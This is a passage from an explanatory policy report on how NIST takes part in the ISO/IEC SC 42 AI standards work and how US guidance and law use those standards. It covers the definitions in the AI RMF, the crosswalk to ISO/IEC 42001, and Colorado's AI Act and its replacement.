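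Whole AI systems are outside the scope. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to this exclusion at the outline stage because many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. It pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the exclusion in 2026, citing a lack of mature practice and literature, but described systems as future work and asked reviewers how it might include more components. The group has the better argument about risk, since customers use a whole system rather than a model alone, but NIST's caution is reasonable for a text meant to be developed quickly.

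### Submission and the risk of crowding out

According to its project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, NIST had not yet submitted either draft, and the documentation draft still needed at least one revision. NIST plans to send each final draft to INCITS/AI, which would decide whether to propose it to SC 42 as a new project.

A ready-made government draft could crowd out other proposals. Experts' time is limited, so a committee may prefer a complete text in ISO format to a rough idea from a small company or another country. Once a project exists, a competing project on the same subject is hard to justify. The first draft also tends to set the structure and definitions, which later comments mostly adjust.

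NIST replies that consensus bodies may change or reject what it sends. In 2025 it expected to have no more influence over the testing standard than a typical contributor has. It is more candid in the 2026 documentation draft, where it expects to "contribute heavily", though as one of many contributors. The voting rules are a safeguard, but they protect better against a bad text than against the advantage of proposing text first.

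The worry seems modest so far. Companies can already bring drafts to SC 42's working groups without public review, whereas comments on NIST's drafts go into the public record. Business groups have been supportive, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's role in bringing government and industry together on such texts essential to American leadership in AI. NIST has also not moved fast enough to shut others out, since neither draft had entered the formal process sixteen months after the launch. For the same reason, the pilot has not yet shown that it saves time overall.

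### Standards for AI agents

CAISI leads the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers how agents work with other software, prove their identity and stay secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Schlenoff describes three strands: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that developers create together, and funding research on security and identity.

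Early work was mostly gathering evidence. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that by late March CAISI had received about 400 responses to a request for information on agent security and had held a workshop on how agents use tools. A separate NIST paper on agent identity drew more than 600 emails, and respondents wanted NIST to build on existing protocols.

The initiative includes a promise to maintain leadership on agents at international standards bodies, without naming SC 42. NIST's March list of SC 42 projects has no entry specific to agents, and its list of CAISI's output up to late November includes no proposal to the subcommittee. Some of this work may never go to SC 42. NIST notes that groups outside the formal standards bodies sometimes create the technical protocols for agents, and developers can adopt those without waiting for an international ballot. SC 42 is more likely to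 work on shared terms and test methods than on protocols.

### Measuring American leadership

The available figures give limited evidence that the United States is achieving its aim of dominance. It held 10 percent fewer ISO posts in 2021 than in 2016. However, that figure covers ISO as a whole and predates most of the policies meant to reverse the decline.

*我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gives a more recent count for China. Sun Wei of the State Administration for Market Regulation said at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that China was leading 29 foundational AI standards projects in ISO and IEC and coordinating 49 more for particular industries. The 29 cannot be read as a share of SC 42's work, because the figure may include projects in other committees. It also appears to mix finished standards with drafts.

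The closest American figure is NIST's list of 14 SC 42 entries, but it is not comparable because it covers only NIST, leaves out projects led by American companies and universities, and counts contributions of any size. A fair comparison would require the nationality and employer of every project leader and editor.

Even that would measure influence poorly, because a project leader has to accept what the group agrees, and one widely used standard can matter more than 20 that nobody buys. Chinese officials seem to recognise that use matters, since they also cited ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard that they say EU bodies use as a reference for assessing compliance. Nationality can also mislead, since SC 42's chair counts as an American post but the chair's employer is a subsidiary of Huawei.

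Counts also miss projects that a country prevents, and in its March presentation NIST encouraged Americans to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". A better measure would be how much regulators, buyers and companies use a standard. Schlenoff lists a NIST report on how to evaluate the impact of AI standards.

NIST's influence also depends on having enough experts to attend working groups over several years. Its March 2026 update to the advisory committee gives no figures for standards staff or travel. But NIST asked the committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that hiring was a constraint.

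## Where US guidance and law use the JTC 1 standards

US documents use JTC 1's AI standards in four ways. An agency can borrow a definition from a standard or match its own framework to one. A law can accept a standard as evidence of good practice or require companies to follow one. Agencies freely borrow definitions and match frameworks in their guidance, but the standards have had little legal effect. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark for companies, but the state replaced the act without ever applying it.

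| Use | Effect on a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a definition | None by itself | The AI RMF's definition of an AI system |
| Matching a framework to a standard | None | The crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accepting a standard as evidence | Following it helps to show that the company met a legal duty | Colorado's 2024 act |
| Requiring a standard | Departing from it breaches a rule or contract | Hypothetical: a contract that demands ISO/IEC 42001 certification |

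### Borrowed definitions

In January 2023, NIST published the AI RMF, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST adapted the guide's definition of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989:2022, SC 42's terminology standard, and a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Congress had written a separate definition into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's March 2026 presentation on AI standards shows the American and ISO/IEC definitions side by side.

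| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | 2020 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Engineered or machine-based | Engineered | Machine-based |
| Objectives | Given | Given and defined by humans | Given and defined by humans |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations and decisions, as examples | Content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions, as examples | Predictions, recommendations or decisions |
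| Influence on real or virtual environments | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Further detail | Autonomy varies | None | The system perceives environments, builds models of them and infers options |

The differences matter most in borderline cases. ISO/IEC 22989 lists content among the outputs, so an image generator plainly counts. The AI RMF introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so an image generator could also count there. The 2020 act has a closed list, so a lawyer would have to argue that a generated picture is a prediction, recommendation or decision. The AI RMF also drops the condition that humans define the objectives, which makes it easier to include an agent that sets its own intermediate goals.

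The AI RMF borrows more directly from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, JTC 1's vocabulary of trustworthiness. It takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from TS 5723, quotes it on safety and adapts its description of resilience. Accuracy, for example, means closeness to the true value or to a value accepted as true. An agency that uses the AI RMF therefore uses some JTC 1 vocabulary, even if its staff haven't read TS 5723.

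Legislators have mostly drawn on sources other than the JTC 1 standards. Colorado's 2024 act named an SC 42 standard, but its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's newer wording.

### The change to "super intelligence"

The newest federal term, "super intelligence", also takes its meaning from the definition in the 2020 act. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that has executive agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

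As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order uses the statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to statutes.

By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its long-standing topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page's menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other agencies also mix the terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) gives examples from the State and Energy Departments. The order applies only to the executive branch, so SC 42 and INCITS/AI can keep their names and vocabulary.

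### ISO/IEC 42001 and its crosswalk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls how it makes or uses AI. To conform, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their impact on people, and assign responsibilities. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures.

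An independent certification body can audit an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, but the AI RMF has no equivalent. Erdal Ozkaya's *AI Governance Crosswalk* (2026) calls the AI RMF "the method" and ISO/IEC 42001 "the proof". The second label overstates what the certificate shows, because it covers management and not the behaviour of a model.

The AI RMF groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides each into numbered outcomes. The crosswalk that NIST hosts sets these outcomes beside related clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. This crosswalk, which NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits to Microsoft, cites the final draft of the standard, not the published text.

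Under Measure 2.11, an organisation evaluates a system's fairness and bias and documents the results. The crosswalk matches this outcome to clause B.5.4, on assessing the system's impact on individuals and groups, and clause B.5.5, on assessing its impact on society.

A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications might, for Measure 2.11, compare approval and error rates for men and women with similar finances. For the two clauses, it would ask who could suffer from a wrong refusal, how badly, and what would happen to a district where the model refused many people. The bank could do either the rate comparison or this impact assessment without doing the other.

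The match therefore shows only that the two texts deal with related subjects, not what the bank did or how well it did it. Neither text sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups. Some matches are even looser, such as those for Measure 2.7, on security and resilience. Its seven matching clauses cover subjects such as data, staff roles and company policies, and none of their titles mentions security.

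INCITS/AI has written several other crosswalks. They differ in detail and leave gaps:

- INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF and ISO 5338 5339* finds no counterpart in ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications, for two of the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". The AI RMF in turn has no counterpart for the standard's controllability and predictability.
- INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025) matches whole functions to the standard on risk management. It lists the clause on an organisation's context under both "govern" and "map".
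- INCITS's *ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF Crosswalk* (2025) covers impact assessment and cites a draft of that standard.

NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or complete coverage. Crosswalks still help organisations find work they can reuse. For example, a company that already follows the AI RMF can see which of its records might help with an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

Influence also runs in the other direction. NIST wants international standards to incorporate the AI RMF, and some already refer to it.

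### Colorado's provision and its repeal

Colorado gave ISO/IEC 42001 a legal role. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required deployers, the businesses that use these systems, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

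Each deployer also had to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable considering the deployer's size, its systems, the sensitivity of its data and one of these benchmarks:

- the latest version of the AI RMF
- ISO/IEC 42001
- another nationally or internationally recognised framework, if it was at least about as strict as the act
- a framework that the attorney general designated

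A deployer that met this and its other duties, including yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers, would have gained a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to rebut. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a programme consistent with the AI RMF as a way to demonstrate reasonable care. Under the act's text, however, the programme was one of several conditions, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would not have been enough.

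The act also offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation themselves, for example through red-teaming. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, reproduces wording for this defence that links the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and". A company relying on those two for the defence might therefore have needed to follow both, whereas either was enough for the risk management programme.

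Courts never had to settle the point because Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. The legislature had moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

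The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), rewrites the whole part of the code that contained the provision. It does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF, and National Law Review notes that the safe harbour for companies following such frameworks is gone. The old text formally stays in the code until the new law takes effect, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as never implemented.

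The legislature also dropped the duty to run a risk management programme, so following ISO/IEC 42001 no longer serves as evidence of meeting that duty. Under the new law, companies must tell consumers when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. They must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

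The attorney general can adopt rules under the new law and could in principle cite a standard in them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) asked for rules that work better with existing compliance regimes. Citing a recognised standard would be one way to do that, but the new law's duties concern notices and appeals, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains little specific guidance on either.

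### Other routes into law and contracts

Two state laws passed in 2025 resemble Colorado's first act but are weaker. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile of the AI RMF or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would plausibly qualify, although the law does not name it. Montana's Right to Compute Act requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a risk management policy, but they only have to consider the AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard on AI or another recognised framework.

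The Food and Drug Administration has a more formal system for accepting standards as evidence. It keeps a public list of recognised standards, and a medical device maker can declare conformity with one of them instead of submitting some of the evidence it would otherwise need. The declaration is voluntary and covers only the points that the standard addresses. JTC 1 documents are eligible, and the agency noted in 2016 guidance on device security that it had recognised ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111, which deal with software vulnerabilities, not AI.

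Federal purchasing could make a voluntary standard mandatory for suppliers. OMB's April 2025 memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 instruct agencies on using and buying AI but do not bind sellers directly. A supplier has to meet ISO/IEC 42001 only if its contract requires it. Circular A-119's preference for consensus standards gives agencies a reason to consider requiring ISO/IEC 42001 but does not oblige them to do so.

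### Objections to relying on the standards

ISO sells most of its standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, so a small firm or a rejected loan applicant has to pay to find out what that standard requires. Crosswalks give them little beyond clause titles. NIST's listing rules call for resources that are free online, yet its list includes crosswalks to ISO standards that readers have to buy.

Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work and keep them independent of governments and large sponsors. Standards also cost little compared with an audit, and ISO publishes its standards' definitions online for free. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a non-profit to post standards that laws had incorporated, though the ruling does not clearly extend to standards that a law only mentions. The objection is strong when a standard is compulsory, but much weaker under a law like Colorado's first act,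 which let companies use the free AI RMF instead.

AI standards also lag behind the technology, as NIST acknowledges. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, and SC 42 is still amending ISO/IEC 22989 to cover generative AI.

The usual answer is that a management standard does not depend on a particular technology. It requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessments, so a company that starts using agents has to assess them. This argument is convincing for ISO/IEC 42001, but less so for standards for definitions and test methods, which have to describe the technology. Legislators can help by citing whichever version of a document is latest, as Colorado did for the AI RMF, although that lets a later committee change what the law refers to.

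The most serious objection to certification is that an auditor checks whether a company has a process for assessing bias, not whether its hiring model is biased. A well-run company can follow every procedure and still release a harmful system, and a customer may mistake the certificate for a safety rating.

Defenders of management system standards answer that a test covers one version of a model on one day, while a management system keeps working after the model changes. The system also makes named people responsible and leaves records that a regulator can inspect. The defenders are right that this is useful evidence of care, which Colorado's first act required companies to show. But it is poor evidence that a particular model is safe or fair, so a buyer who needs to know that also needs test results.
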